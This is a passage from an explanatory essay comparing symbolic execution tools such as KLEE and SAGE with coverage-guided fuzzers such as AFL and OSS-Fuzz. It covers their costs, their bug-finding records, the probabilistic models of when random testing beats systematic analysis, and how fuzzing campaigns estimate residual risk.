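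Exact conditions can also keep the solver from finding useful inputs. Yun and colleagues give an example, again from `file`, in which the program first checks whether a character is printable (codes 32 to 126) and later whether its code is 127. If the recorded run used the letter A, the path constraint requires a printable character, so the solver rules out 127, even though the second check doesn't depend on the outcome of the first. An engine could reach the 127 case by negating the first condition and then the second, but this takes an extra round of symbolic execution.

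### Modelling the operating system

Programs often call the operating system to open files, read data or allocate memory. An engine that forks can't pass all these calls on, because its states would interfere with each other. If one state deletes a file, the file should still exist in the others.

KLEE's developers therefore wrote about 2,500 lines of C that simulate some 40 system calls. The simulated file system is crude, with one directory and a fixed number of symbolic files, but it still adds paths to explore. If a program opens a file whose name is symbolic, KLEE has to follow one path for each symbolic file and another for the case where the file doesn't exist. The code also lets KLEE simulate failed system calls, which are hard to produce in ordinary testing. For `pwd`, which prints the current directory, simulated failures raised line coverage from 21.2% to 72.6%.

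Such models are hard to complete. Yun and colleagues found that angr, the engine inside the hybrid fuzzer Driller, supported 22 of the 337 system calls in version 2.6 of the Linux kernel. It also modelled some functions incorrectly. A program can use `mmap()` to load a file's contents into memory, but angr's version ignored the file and returned empty memory, so Driller couldn't generate any test cases for the image library libtiff.

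S2E, another engine, avoids the models by executing the operating system symbolically along with the program, but Yun and colleagues judged this too slow for practical testing. SAGE works from a recording of a real run, so it has the correct result of every call to Windows in that run. But it can't always determine how those results would change with a different input.

### The emulation itself

Even without forking or solving, an engine must process the program's instructions and update its symbolic expressions. Yun and colleagues isolated this overhead by running programs that compute checksums along a single path with no solving. KLEE ran them around 3,000 times slower than native execution. angr ran them more than 321,000 times slower, taking almost eight minutes for a job that normally takes about a millisecond.

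These two figures come from different programs, so they aren't a fair comparison of the engines. Yun and colleagues tested angr on another implementation of one of the standard checksum tools because angr didn't support a system call those tools use. KLEE ran that implementation only a few hundred times slower than native code, and about 1,600 times faster than angr.

Symbolic execution engines are slow partly because they usually translate the program into a simpler language first. This makes the engines easier to write, because someone has to work out by hand how each instruction affects symbolic values. A 64-bit Intel processor has 1,795 instructions, while LLVM's language, which KLEE uses, has 62. But one machine instruction often becomes several simpler ones, and angr's translation made programs 4.69 times longer on average. Engines also translate and emulate whole blocks of code at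 a time, although in blocks that handle symbolic data, only about 30% of the instructions need symbolic treatment and the rest could run natively.

These two factors account for only a small part of the 321,000-fold slowdown. Most of the rest presumably comes from interpreting each instruction in software, and angr is written largely in Python, which is slow.

Yun and colleagues found the result surprising, since researchers generally blamed path explosion and constraint solving for the slowness of symbolic execution. In 2025, Bailey and Nicholas still call solving the primary bottleneck. The measurements don't settle which is the main bottleneck, because they were taken with solving switched off. They show that emulation is expensive, but not what share of a normal run it takes, and that share will depend on the program. They also reflect the engines as they were in 2018. Yun and colleagues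 built QSYM specifically to reduce the emulation overhead.

### What the expense buys

In return, the engine can find an input that meets a precisely stated condition, even if the original run didn't come close to meeting it. Suppose a program writes to position x of a ten-place buffer, and x comes from the input. A run with x = 1 is harmless, but the engine can take the condition for a safe write, 0 ≤ x < 10, negate it and solve for a value such as 10, which overruns the buffer. This doesn't help with our parser, where the position is an ordinary number on any given path. KLEE and SAGE each found dozens of new bugs by solving for inputs.

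SAGE could find a bug in the Windows code for ANI animated cursors, for which Microsoft issued an emergency patch in April 2007. An earlier fix had made the code check the length of the first header record in a file, but not of any later ones. Extensive blackbox fuzzing had missed the bug, apparently because every seed had just one header. Godefroid and colleagues gave SAGE a file that also had only one header, and no description of the file format. The first run produced 341 conditions. After 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 test cases, SAGE had relabelled another record as a second header and crashed the parser. A fuzzer might also have found the bug if someone had thought to give it a seed with two headers.

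### Proving the ANI parser safe

Christakis and Godefroid later went back to the ANI parser to find out whether any such bugs were left. As King had noted, exploring every path can amount to a proof. This requires the engine to check every memory access for all the inputs on each path, the path constraints to be exact, and the solver to always reach an answer.

SAGE normally takes shortcuts that break these conditions, so Christakis and Godefroid turned those shortcuts off. They also added support for the processor instructions SAGE was missing, and checked that the solver never timed out and that no run diverged. They set out to prove "attacker memory safety", which means that nobody can cause an out-of-bounds memory access by choosing the contents of the file. This property doesn't rule out other memory errors, such as those in code that runs only after a trusted system call fails, and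 it doesn't cover whether the cursor is displayed correctly.

The parser involves at least 350 functions, but the proof could treat 47 as top-level functions, which compile to about 3,050 machine instructions, and inline the rest. Christakis and Godefroid started with functions that call few others and allowed up to 12 hours for each function. They ran each one in isolation on arbitrary inputs, and to their surprise, the proof succeeded for 34 of the 47 with almost no extra help.

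The other 13 functions were difficult mainly because of loops whose number of iterations depends on the file. Only about ten bytes of an ANI file, plus its total size, control all of these loops. Christakis and Godefroid fixed those values by hand. This left one function with only four paths, whatever values they chose, so they could verify it straight away. For the last 12, they also needed a total of five summaries. To keep the formulas short, they placed these where a function returned little more than success or failure.

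The file size was the hardest limit to raise. For the function at the very top of the parser, the work grew like this:

| File size (bytes) | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 81 seconds |
| 90 | 358 | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 1,297 | 67 minutes |
| 110 | 8,081 | 7 hours 7 minutes |

The last ten bytes multiplied the time by more than six. At that rate, 120 bytes would take nearly two days, so the proof stops at 110. It also assumes that each frame of the animation contains only one image. These are severe restrictions, since the ordinary cursor file that Godefroid and colleagues used as a seed in 2008 was about 10,000 bytes long.

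The parser also wasn't memory safe. Christakis and Godefroid found several real buffer overruns, all with the same cause, which they believed would be hard to exploit and which Microsoft fixed in the next version of Windows. They also found overruns that were harmless because Windows always reserves at least eight bytes, even when a program asks for fewer. Some code deliberately reads memory that may not be there and catches the resulting error. The proof applies only to a parser with the real overruns fixed, and it sets the other two cases aside. Christakis and Godefroid concluded that further overruns under an attacker's control were "unlikely", which is weaker than one might expect from a proof.

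Still, the whole project took only three months, and nobody had to annotate the code. Interactive proofs cover more but have taken far more work. More than ten people worked for several years to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor, a program of about 100,000 lines that runs several operating systems on one machine, and they wrote over 13,500 lines of annotations. Their goal was to prove that the hypervisor behaves correctly, including when several processors run it at once. The ANI parser handles one file at a time, and its proof covers only memory accesses.

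## Which approach found more bugs in practice?

Fuzzers have found far more bugs than symbolic execution tools. Google's fuzzing service for open-source software has helped fix more than 50,000 bugs, while KLEE's best-known results add up to a few dozen, and the SAGE team could not publish its count. But people have run fuzzers on many more programs and with much more computing power, so we can't tell from the totals alone which method is better.

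### SAGE and KLEE

The best evidence for symbolic execution comes from Microsoft's SAGE. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report in *Billions and Billions of Constraints* that SAGE found about one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing (including SAGE) found during the development of Windows 7. Teams typically ran SAGE last, so blackbox fuzzing and static analysis, which checks code without running it, had already missed the bugs SAGE found. According to an earlier draft by Bounimova and colleagues, SAGE had run for over 400 machine-years on hundreds of Windows applications by 2012. By 2013 the total had passed 500.

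The one-third figure is hard to compare with other results because the total is unknown. Bounimova and colleagues say they can't reveal how many crashes SAGE found. They also point out that their data come from production runs, where they didn't choose the programs or settings, and not from controlled experiments.

KLEE's results are public but come from much smaller programs. Cadar and colleagues ran it on all 89 stand-alone programs in the GNU Coreutils, which they considered arguably the most heavily tested open-source programs. KLEE's tests covered over 90% of the lines in each program on average, well above the developers' own test suite. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, including three in the Coreutils that everyone had missed for over 15 years.

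### ffmpeg, AFL and OSS-Fuzz

The most striking early result for fuzzing came from ffmpeg, a library for recording, converting and streaming audio and video, which Chrome and the VLC player both use. In *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*, Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) describe their two-year fuzzing campaign at Google. They started with about 500 processor cores, very simple mutations and public sample media files. Later they moved to 2,000 cores, better mutations and extra sample files that improved coverage.

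By the end of the fuzzing, ffmpeg's developers had made 1,120 fixes that credited Jurczyk and Coldwind. The bugs included reads and writes outside arrays, uses of uninitialised memory, division errors and attempts to free the same memory twice. Each round of fuzzing typically produced fewer crashes than the one before, but Jurczyk and Coldwind still advised people not to open untrusted media files with ffmpeg until a round produced no crashes.

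AFL has no official count of the bugs it has found, but Böhme and colleagues credit it with discovering hundreds of high-impact vulnerabilities. According to AFL's documentation, fuzzing in general has found "the vast majority" of the bugs that let attackers run their own code or gain extra privileges in security-critical software. The documentation gives no figures for this.

OSS-Fuzz is the largest effort, launched by Google in 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects for free. It now runs libFuzzer, AFL++ and a similar fuzzer called Honggfuzz, together with sanitizers. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects after five months, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. The latest specific totals, on the project page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding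 to Fixing* (2026) gives only a rough figure of "tens of thousands of bugs".

Most of these bugs are not as bad as a buffer overrun. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, classified 23,907 reports from 316 projects, dated between 2016 and 2020:

| Type of bug | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Mainly makes the program unavailable (time-outs, running out of memory, null pointers and similar) | 52% |
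| Unintended program logic (integer overflows, failed assertions and similar) | 23% |
| Reads memory that it shouldn't | 14% |
| Writes past the end of a buffer | 2% |

The overrun in our parser belongs in the last row, which contains only 438 reports. Ding and Le Goues also found that 13% of the bugs were flaky, meaning the same input didn't reliably reproduce them, and that 22% were still unfixed when the data was collected. So the OSS-Fuzz total overstates the number of serious security holes. SAGE's unpublished count would need the same correction, since it also comes from crashes.

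### What else the totals measure

How many bugs each tool gets credit for depends heavily on the order in which people ran them. Suppose that blackbox fuzzing can find 80 of a program's bugs and SAGE can find 100, and that 60 of these are the same. If SAGE runs last, it gets credit for 40 of the 120 bugs, or one third. If it runs first, it gets credit for 100. But SAGE would also get credit for one third if it could find only 40 bugs and blackbox fuzzing could find none of those. The Windows 7 result is consistent with both cases. It shows that SAGE added a lot to what Microsoft was already doing, but not how well SAGE would have done alone.

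The Windows 7 result also doesn't show that SAGE would have added as much after a coverage-guided fuzzer. Windows 7 came out in 2009, several years before AFL, and the fuzzers that had already tested its parsers were blackbox tools. AFL might have easily found some of the bugs they missed.

The campaigns also differed in how much computing power they used. If the ffmpeg campaign kept its cores busy for the whole two years, it used between 1,000 and 4,000 core-years on one library. SAGE had used 400 machine-years by 2012, or about one or two for each application. SAGE's machines had several cores each, so the units don't match exactly. OSS-Fuzz was running 10 trillion inputs a day in 2017. If it kept up that rate for its first five months, it ran about 1.5 trillion inputs for every bug it found.

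Part of this advantage is fair, though, because a fuzzer can make good use of thousands of cores. As Böhme and colleagues note, the seeds it has kept are its only internal state, so many copies can work in parallel and just exchange files. A method that gets better results with more machines has a real advantage over one that doesn't. The totals don't show how much is due to that advantage and how much to Google's willingness to pay for the machines.

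Fuzzers also had more users. Anyone could download AFL, but SAGE was available only inside Microsoft. Google paid projects to adopt fuzzing. SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations* reports that rewards for joining OSS-Fuzz initially ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. Microsoft required fuzzing for code that handles untrusted input, but it didn't require any team to use SAGE.

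KLEE was public too, and outside users were running it by 2010, but nobody has credited it with a list of bugs anything like AFL's, so availability can't fully explain the difference. But KLEE was harder to use on a large application than AFL, because it needs the program compiled to LLVM bitcode and a model of the operating system.

The same method can give very different results depending on who sets it up. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding these two image-processing projects to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours, and eventually more than 425, even though people had already fuzzed and audited both projects widely and one experienced researcher thought the easy bugs were gone. A gap of hundreds of bugs between a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool could therefore easily come from the set-up as well.

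### KLEE and AFLFast on the same programs

A fair test would give both methods the same programs, the same time and no help from earlier tools. Nobody seems to have compared SAGE and AFL this way on large applications. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) makes a similar comparison between a fuzzer and a language-model system, on one JavaScript engine over the same six months.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Böhme and colleagues, who compared KLEE with AFLFast, their modified version of AFL. They used the programs and settings from the original KLEE paper, which should if anything favour KLEE. Of the nine errors in KLEE's own benchmark, KLEE found six faster than AFLFast. But AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE didn't find within the one-hour limit. On 50 programs, AFLFast covered an average of 82% of the executable lines and KLEE 78%.

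Böhme and colleagues conclude that AFLFast is "significantly more effective" at finding vulnerabilities. That seems a bit strong, given that each side found so few bugs and the team was testing its own tool. The coverage figures are close, and the team reports that combining the two tools worked best.

The paper attributes AFLFast's five extra bugs to how the two tools detect errors. KLEE can report an error only if its formulas describe the error correctly and its simulated operating system behaves like the real one. AFLFast runs the program and checks whether it crashes, so it doesn't need a model of how the crash happens.

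Other comparisons don't settle the question. Stephens and colleagues found a much wider gap on small programs written for a hacking competition, where AFL crashed 68 and symbolic execution 16. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Dresel, Payer and colleagues present a new concolic engine that runs without a fuzzer and matched or beat established fuzzers in coverage on a few benchmark programs. The paper argues that recent concolic engines have done badly alone partly because their designers built them to assist fuzzers. None of these tests included the large applications on which SAGE earned its reputation.

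### Zalewski's case for simple tools

Before Michal Zalewski wrote AFL, he tried a more sophisticated design, which he describes in AFL++'s *Historical Notes*. In 2007 he released bunny-the-fuzzer, which evolved its inputs over generations, much as AFL does, but also tried to work out how individual input bits affected the program's internal state. This made it complicated and brittle, and every other program needed a tweak or two to work with it. The results weren't much better than those of simple brute-force tools, so he gave up on it.

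Part of his argument is about speed. If an analysis makes each run 10 times more likely to find a bug but 100 times slower, the user finds a tenth as many bugs in the same time. This is why AFL runs most programs at close to their normal speed. If the coverage feedback is useless on some program, the user has lost very little and still has an ordinary fuzzer.

A simple fuzzer is more reliable because it has few ways to go wrong. A tool that analyzes a program's logic can model an instruction or trace the source of data incorrectly, and it may then do worse than blind mutation. An inexperienced user may not notice, because the tool still runs and produces test cases. Zalewski therefore gave AFL only three settings, for the output file, the memory limit and the time limit, and designed the rest to work without adjustment.

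He also thought researchers underestimated simple fuzzing. He gave the ffmpeg campaign as an example, and wrote that nobody had shown symbolic execution could easily match it on equally complex software. This was a fair challenge to published research, but Microsoft kept SAGE's numbers secret, so SAGE might have met it without his knowing.

In 2010, a KLEE user tried to reproduce the Coreutils bugs from the 2008 KLEE paper and couldn't. Cristian Cadar, one of KLEE's creators, replied on the project's mailing list that the current version no longer found the paper's bugs in `mkdir` and `mkfifo`. He recommended going back to older versions of KLEE and LLVM, and said it would be useful to know the cause. Someone who had run the new version on an unfamiliar program would have had no known bugs to check it against, and could have taken the lack of errors as a sign that the program had no such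 bugs.

SAGE had similar trouble on a larger scale. At first, a run could fail because of a wrong setting or a full disk, and the team might not find out until weeks later. In one session, 62% of about 300 runs had failures in symbolic execution that the same programs hadn't caused in the previous session. Bounimova and colleagues traced the problem to a change in the compiler that Microsoft used to build the programs. Such a change doesn't alter what a program does, so it wouldn't have affected a blackbox fuzzer.

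However, fuzzers can fail quietly too. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that some projects in OSS-Fuzz don't build properly, so the service isn't fuzzing them, though their developers may believe that Google is protecting them. The multimedia framework GStreamer did build, but after seven years in OSS-Fuzz it had only two harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code. A GitHub researcher then found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Zalewski's argument is still right about the tool itself, since AFL needs less expert attention than KLEE, but someone still has to write the harnesses and check the coverage.

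### Why SAGE was worth the trouble

Bounimova and colleagues had most of the problems that Zalewski warned about, and they solved them with people and monitoring. They built SAGAN, which recorded what happened in every run, and JobCenter, which restarted and reconfigured runs. After they fixed the compiler problem, the share of runs with symbolic execution failures fell from 62% to 11%. They also learned from SAGAN that over 90% of the worst gaps in SAGE's handling of instructions involved shift instructions, so they added support for those instructions. When they limited the time and number of constraints for each symbolic execution, SAGE completed 5.3 times as many per run.

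This made economic sense for Microsoft, though a volunteer who maintains an image library could never do it. Windows contains parsers for hundreds of file formats, and a security hole in any of them may require a patch for more than a billion PCs, which costs millions of dollars. A tool that finds a few bugs that everything else has missed can therefore save enough to pay for many machines. Bounimova and colleagues say that SAGE saved Microsoft millions, although they don't show the calculation. Product teams kept running SAGE when they didn't have to, which gives the claim some independent support. The SAGE team had to win them over by repeatedly finding new security bugs in their software.

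SAGE's slowness also mattered less because its targets were themselves slow to run. Bounimova and colleagues give figures for one symbolic execution of a large Office application reading a 47-kilobyte file. Symbolic execution took 2,745 seconds and constraint solving took 953, producing 2,980 new tests, or one every 1.24 seconds. A fuzzer running our parser could try more than a thousand inputs in that time. But the Office run involved about 1.5 billion instructions, which takes a processor around half a second even at full speed. On that program, generating and running one of SAGE's tests takes only three or four times as long as running a random one, so Zalewski's 100-fold slowdown doesn't apply. It would apply if someone extracted the application's parser and fuzzed it through a small harness, as OSS-Fuzz asks its projects to do.

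The two accounts don't really contradict each other. Zalewski wanted a tool that anyone could use to find bugs in any program on the first day. Microsoft had already fuzzed its programs and wanted to find the bugs that fuzzing had missed.

### What each method tends to miss

Fuzzers are good at finding bugs when they can reach the buggy code and many different inputs trigger the bug. In 2012, ffmpeg was an ideal target because it was a large, complicated parser with plenty of sample files and many bugs that nobody had looked for.

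Coverage-guided fuzzers are bad at finding bugs that need an exact value. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number sent by the client. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without crashing it. It had covered every line, and edge coverage gave it no guidance toward 4,312. Logging comparisons doesn't help either, because the code never compares the number with anything. KLEE's check before each division would probably catch this bug quickly, because the solver only has to solve 4,312 − x = 0. The ANI bug that SAGE found was similar, because it needed a second header.

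Symbolic execution tends to miss bugs that involve unmodelled system calls or come after calculations the solver can't handle. A fuzzer can run such code directly if it has a seed that gets that far.

Some bugs are hard for both approaches to find. GitHub mentions one in the XML library libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to one megabyte by default. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, appears only after a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero. The demonstration took 12 hours to run, while most fuzzers stop a run after a fraction of a second. GitHub suggests static analysis, manual review or concolic execution for these bugs, but an engine that creates an unknown for every byte of the input would also struggle with two gigabytes.

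Neither method finds bugs in code that nobody thought to test. Ubuntu's document viewer came with a library for DjVu files, an old format for scanned documents, but the OSS-Fuzz build for Poppler didn't include it. The library contained a critical vulnerability that let an attacker take over a computer when the user opened a malicious file.

Both methods also miss wrong answers when crashes are the only oracle. To catch such errors, Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to compare Coreutils programs with their equivalents in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools for small devices. Where the two were supposed to behave identically and didn't, at least one was probably wrong. KLEE found many such differences, including real errors that didn't cause a crash. A fuzzer can use the same oracle by running both programs on each input and comparing their outputs.

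## When does cheap sampling beat careful analysis, and where does it run out?

Sampling beats careful analysis as long as its speed makes up for its lower chance of success on each run. Zalewski's rule of thumb, in the design notes that AFL++ still hosts, is that a tool ten times likelier to find a bug but a hundred times slower is a bad deal. The rule uses fixed numbers, but a fuzzer finds the easy bugs first, so its chance of finding a new one falls as the campaign goes on. After a month, the slower tool may be the better choice, even if it wasn't on the first day.

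### A race between two testers

Böhme and Paul (2015) compare a random tester with an ideal systematic tester in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*. They divide a program's inputs into k classes, so that the inputs in a class either all trigger the same error or all run correctly. The random tester picks inputs uniformly at random and spends one unit of time on each. The systematic tester picks at random from the classes it hasn't tried yet and tests one input from that class, but each test takes c units of time because the tester must analyse the program first.

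In the first version of the race, the goal is to reach a given confidence x, which means that the classes the tester has hit contain a share x of all possible inputs. If x is 0.9 and no test has failed, the program works correctly on at least 90% of its inputs.

A short calculation shows how slow the systematic tester can afford to be. (Böhme and Paul reach the same limit by a longer route.) After n random inputs, the chance that the random tester has missed a class with a share p of all inputs is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). The expected share of inputs in missed classes is therefore at most

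p₁·e^(−np₁) + p₂·e^(−np₂) + … + pₖ·e^(−npₖ)

A large class adds little to this sum because the tester has almost certainly hit it. A tiny class adds little because it contains few inputs. The term p·e^(−np) is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. So with k classes, the missed share is at most k/(en). This falls to 1 − x, and the random tester reaches confidence x on average, by

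n = k / (e(1 − x))

The systematic tester needs to hit about kx classes for the same confidence, which takes ckx units of time. It can finish first only if ckx is less than k/(e(1 − x)), which means

c < 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

The limit on how long a systematic test can take, relative to a random one, doesn't depend on the number of classes. At 90% confidence, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to be more efficient. For example, with 1,000 classes, the systematic tester needs 900 tests and the random tester needs at most 3,679, about 4.1 times as many.

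| Confidence | Limit on c for any program | Limit on c if all classes are the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |
| 99.99% | 3,700 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 370,000 | 13.8 |

Careful analysis becomes more attractive as the required confidence rises, but how much more depends on the sizes of the classes. Böhme and Paul simulated four size distributions, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 repetitions each. At 99% confidence, the systematic tester had to take no more than 7 units per test to keep up with random sampling in any of the four, far below the limit of 37 in the table. That limit is close to exact for a program in which one class contains about 97% of the inputs and the rest are tiny and equal in size, but none of the simulated programs had a distribution like that.

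Many parsers do have one enormous class, though, which makes the measure of confidence itself questionable. On the parser from the first section, a single random input almost certainly has the wrong tag, which puts it in a class with more than 99.9999999% of all inputs. The tester therefore reaches that confidence after one run without having tested anything of interest. Böhme and Paul discuss the same problem with programs that read XML. They address it by counting only valid inputs and assuming that both testers can generate them.

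### Looking for one rare bug

In the second version of the race, the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time T. The systematic tester completes T/c tests, so its chance of having hit any particular class is T/(ck). If the smallest class with an error contains a share q of the inputs, the random tester hits each class with an error with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)^T. The random tester therefore finds more errors on average if c is greater than

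(T/k) / (1 − (1 − q)^T)

Suppose a program has 100 classes and its only bug needs one exact 32-bit value, so q is 2^−32. A fuzzer that does 1,000 runs a second makes 86.4 million runs in a day and has a 2% chance of hitting the bug. A solver that took 12 hours per input and chose blindly among the 100 classes would produce two inputs in a day and have the same 2% chance. Any solver that took less than 12 hours per input, the time the fuzzer needs for about 43 million runs, would therefore beat the fuzzer. A real solver needs well under a second for a simple comparison with a constant.

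The figure of 43 million is 2^32/100, or 1/(kq), which the formula reduces to when T is short compared with the 50 days the fuzzer would need on average. This is Zalewski's rule with different numbers. Each systematic test is 43 million times more likely to hit the bug than a random one, so it can be up to 43 million times slower and still do at least as well.

Now suppose one random input in 286 triggers the bug, as with the parser's overrun once the tag is right. With the same 100 classes and a budget of one second, the limit on c is about 10, so the solver would have to produce and run an input every 10 milliseconds. Most symbolic execution engines are far slower. The same solver can therefore save a lot of time at one branch and waste it at the next, which is the basic argument for hybrid fuzzers.

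Böhme and Paul consider a case in between. A program has a million paths, and one input in 100 million follows the rarest. The random tester takes 10 milliseconds per test, and the goal is to cover as many paths as possible in one hour. They would choose symbolic execution only if it took less than about a second per path.

### Switching at the right moment

In this model, random testing slows down over time and systematic testing doesn't. Böhme and Paul therefore propose a hybrid strategy:

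1. Test at random, and record when each new class turns up.
2. After each discovery, fit an exponential curve to the recorded times and use it to predict how long the next discovery will take.
3. When the prediction exceeds c, switch to systematic testing and stay with it.

With 1,000 classes of equal size and c = 5, the random tester finds the first 800 in about 1,600 units of time. By then only a fifth of the inputs belong to new classes, so each discovery takes five runs on average, and it is time to switch. The systematic tester finds the other 200 classes in 1,000 units, for a total of about 2,600. Systematic testing alone would take 5,000 units, and random testing alone about 7,500.

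On average, the hybrid is never slower than either method alone, provided that c is known, switching takes no time and the systematic tester doesn't repeat classes that the random tester has already found. In the simulations, it beat both methods on three of the four distributions and roughly matched the better one on the fourth. There, most classes contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 runs, and the systematic tester could take 100 times as long per test and still do as well.

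### Real fuzzers and real solvers

The ideal systematic tester sorts inputs by how they behave, which no real tool does. A symbolic execution engine sorts them by path instead, and many paths can lead to the same bug. Behind the parser's tag check, every path has the same number of inputs, and one path in 286 ends in the overrun. An engine that picked paths at random would therefore need as many tries as a fuzzer that picks bytes at random, and it would have to run a solver each time. Böhme and Paul conclude that real systematic tools have to take less time per test than the paper's limits suggest.

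The time a systematic test takes also isn't constant. The first tests of a program are quick to generate, but reaching the last uncovered branches can take a long time. Larger programs may also take longer to analyse. Böhme and Paul point out that the limit on c for a given confidence doesn't depend on the program's size, so if c keeps growing with size, random testing must beat systematic testing on any large enough program.

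But c is a ratio, and larger programs also take longer to run. On the large Office application that SAGE tested, a SAGE test took only three or four times as long as a random one. With classes of equal size, an ideal tester with that ratio would overtake random testing once it had covered between 94% and 98% of the inputs. The extra time per test is reasonable for a team that has already fuzzed its software heavily and wants to find the remaining bugs.

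The model also puts symbolic execution at a disadvantage by assuming that the systematic tester chooses classes at random. A real engine can prioritize paths close to uncovered code, as KLEE does, and may reach the interesting classes sooner.

Fuzzers don't sample uniformly either. Most mutate seeds, so their chance of hitting a class of inputs can be much higher or lower than that class's share of all inputs.

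The largest omission is coverage feedback. When the parser checks its tag one byte at a time, feedback cuts the expected work from 4.3 billion runs to about 37,000. In the example with 100 classes, a solver would then be worth using only if it took less compute than a few hundred runs, rather than 43 million. The comparison therefore has to be made branch by branch, and a branch that is hard for one fuzzer may be easy for another.

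### The price of the next bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how quickly coverage-guided fuzzers run out of easy finds. They ran libFuzzer and AFL on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total. Of these programs, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, and they fuzzed each one four times for six hours, without seed files. Another 25 programs each contained a known vulnerability.

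Adding machines found the same bugs much faster. On the 25 programs, 512 machines took less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of new bugs, so finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines. The same was true of covering new code.

Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by dividing all the times from runs on one machine by 512, as if that machine had been 512 times faster. Their result is therefore about the number of inputs, and it overstates what extra machines would achieve, because fuzzers on separate machines have to exchange the seeds they find. In a preliminary test, 32 fuzzers that didn't share seeds scaled hardly any better than 32 blackbox fuzzers.

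The pattern also didn't fit every program. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more edges in 45 minutes than 8 did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly rose faster than expected, so Böhme and Falk let AFL run for three months. They found two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling. A fuzzer that seems to have levelled off may therefore be about to reach a new part of the program.

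The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found because some bugs are much less likely to be triggered than others. If one input in a million triggers a bug, a fuzzer will probably miss it until it has tried about a million inputs, and will probably have found it after a few million. After n inputs, it has therefore found most of the bugs with odds better than 1 in n, and few of the others. If a program has about as many bugs with odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, each doubling of n yields about the same number of new bugs. When Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 classes with odds spread this way, they got curves much like the measured ones.

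The law doesn't hold if only one bug is left or if all the remaining bugs are equally likely. In those cases, doubling the number of machines almost doubles the chance of finding a particular bug, until that chance reaches about 63%.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with an imaginary case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. They also put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, finds even one bug at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

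The law assumes that everyone keeps using the same fuzzer. In a discussion that Böhme and Falk quote, Cornelius Aschermann objects that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed, since a fuzzer that uses the input format's grammar can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. A solver can similarly help with a single branch, finding a bug with odds of 1 in 4 billion in one query. A fuzzer that can already find bugs with odds of 1 in 1,000 would need about 22 more doublings of computing power to find it.

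Böhme and Falk also recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage, because a small difference in coverage after a fixed time can reflect a large difference in efficiency. AFLFast covered 82% of lines in the Coreutils and KLEE covered 78%, so the difference in their efficiency may be larger than the difference in coverage.

### When a fuzzer finds nothing

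Most well-tested programs eventually reach a point where a fuzzer runs for days without a crash. A symbolic execution engine that explores every path can prove there is nothing to find, but a fuzzer never finishes. Hamlet and Taylor argued that no amount of fuzzing lets anyone report with any confidence that no vulnerability exists.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposes a weaker kind of assurance borrowed from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't seen. For a fuzzer, the inputs are the insects and the paths they take through the program are the species. The residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. If every new bug counts as new behavior, this risk can't be greater than the probability that the next input shows new behavior.

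The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of inputs. If the inputs are independent, any one of them could equally well have come last. That input would then have been a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, which means its species is a singleton. The share of such inputs is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next input is a discovery.

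Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week, with AddressSanitizer switched on, and found no crashes. The first day looked like this:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

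AFL's display doesn't include the estimate. New paths were about nine times rarer after 24 hours than after 12, but the display shows the time since the last new path, from which a user might conclude that the fuzzer was doing better.

A crashing input would count as a new path here, so the chance that the next input crashes the program should be at most about 1 in 1.3 million. If the inputs were independent, the bound would be tighter. With a crash probability of 3/n per input, n independent inputs would all miss the crash only about 5% of the time, and for 124.8 million inputs without a crash, 3/n is about 1 in 42 million. But AFL's inputs aren't independent, and the singletons at least show whether AFL is still reaching unfamiliar code, where a crash may be more likely.

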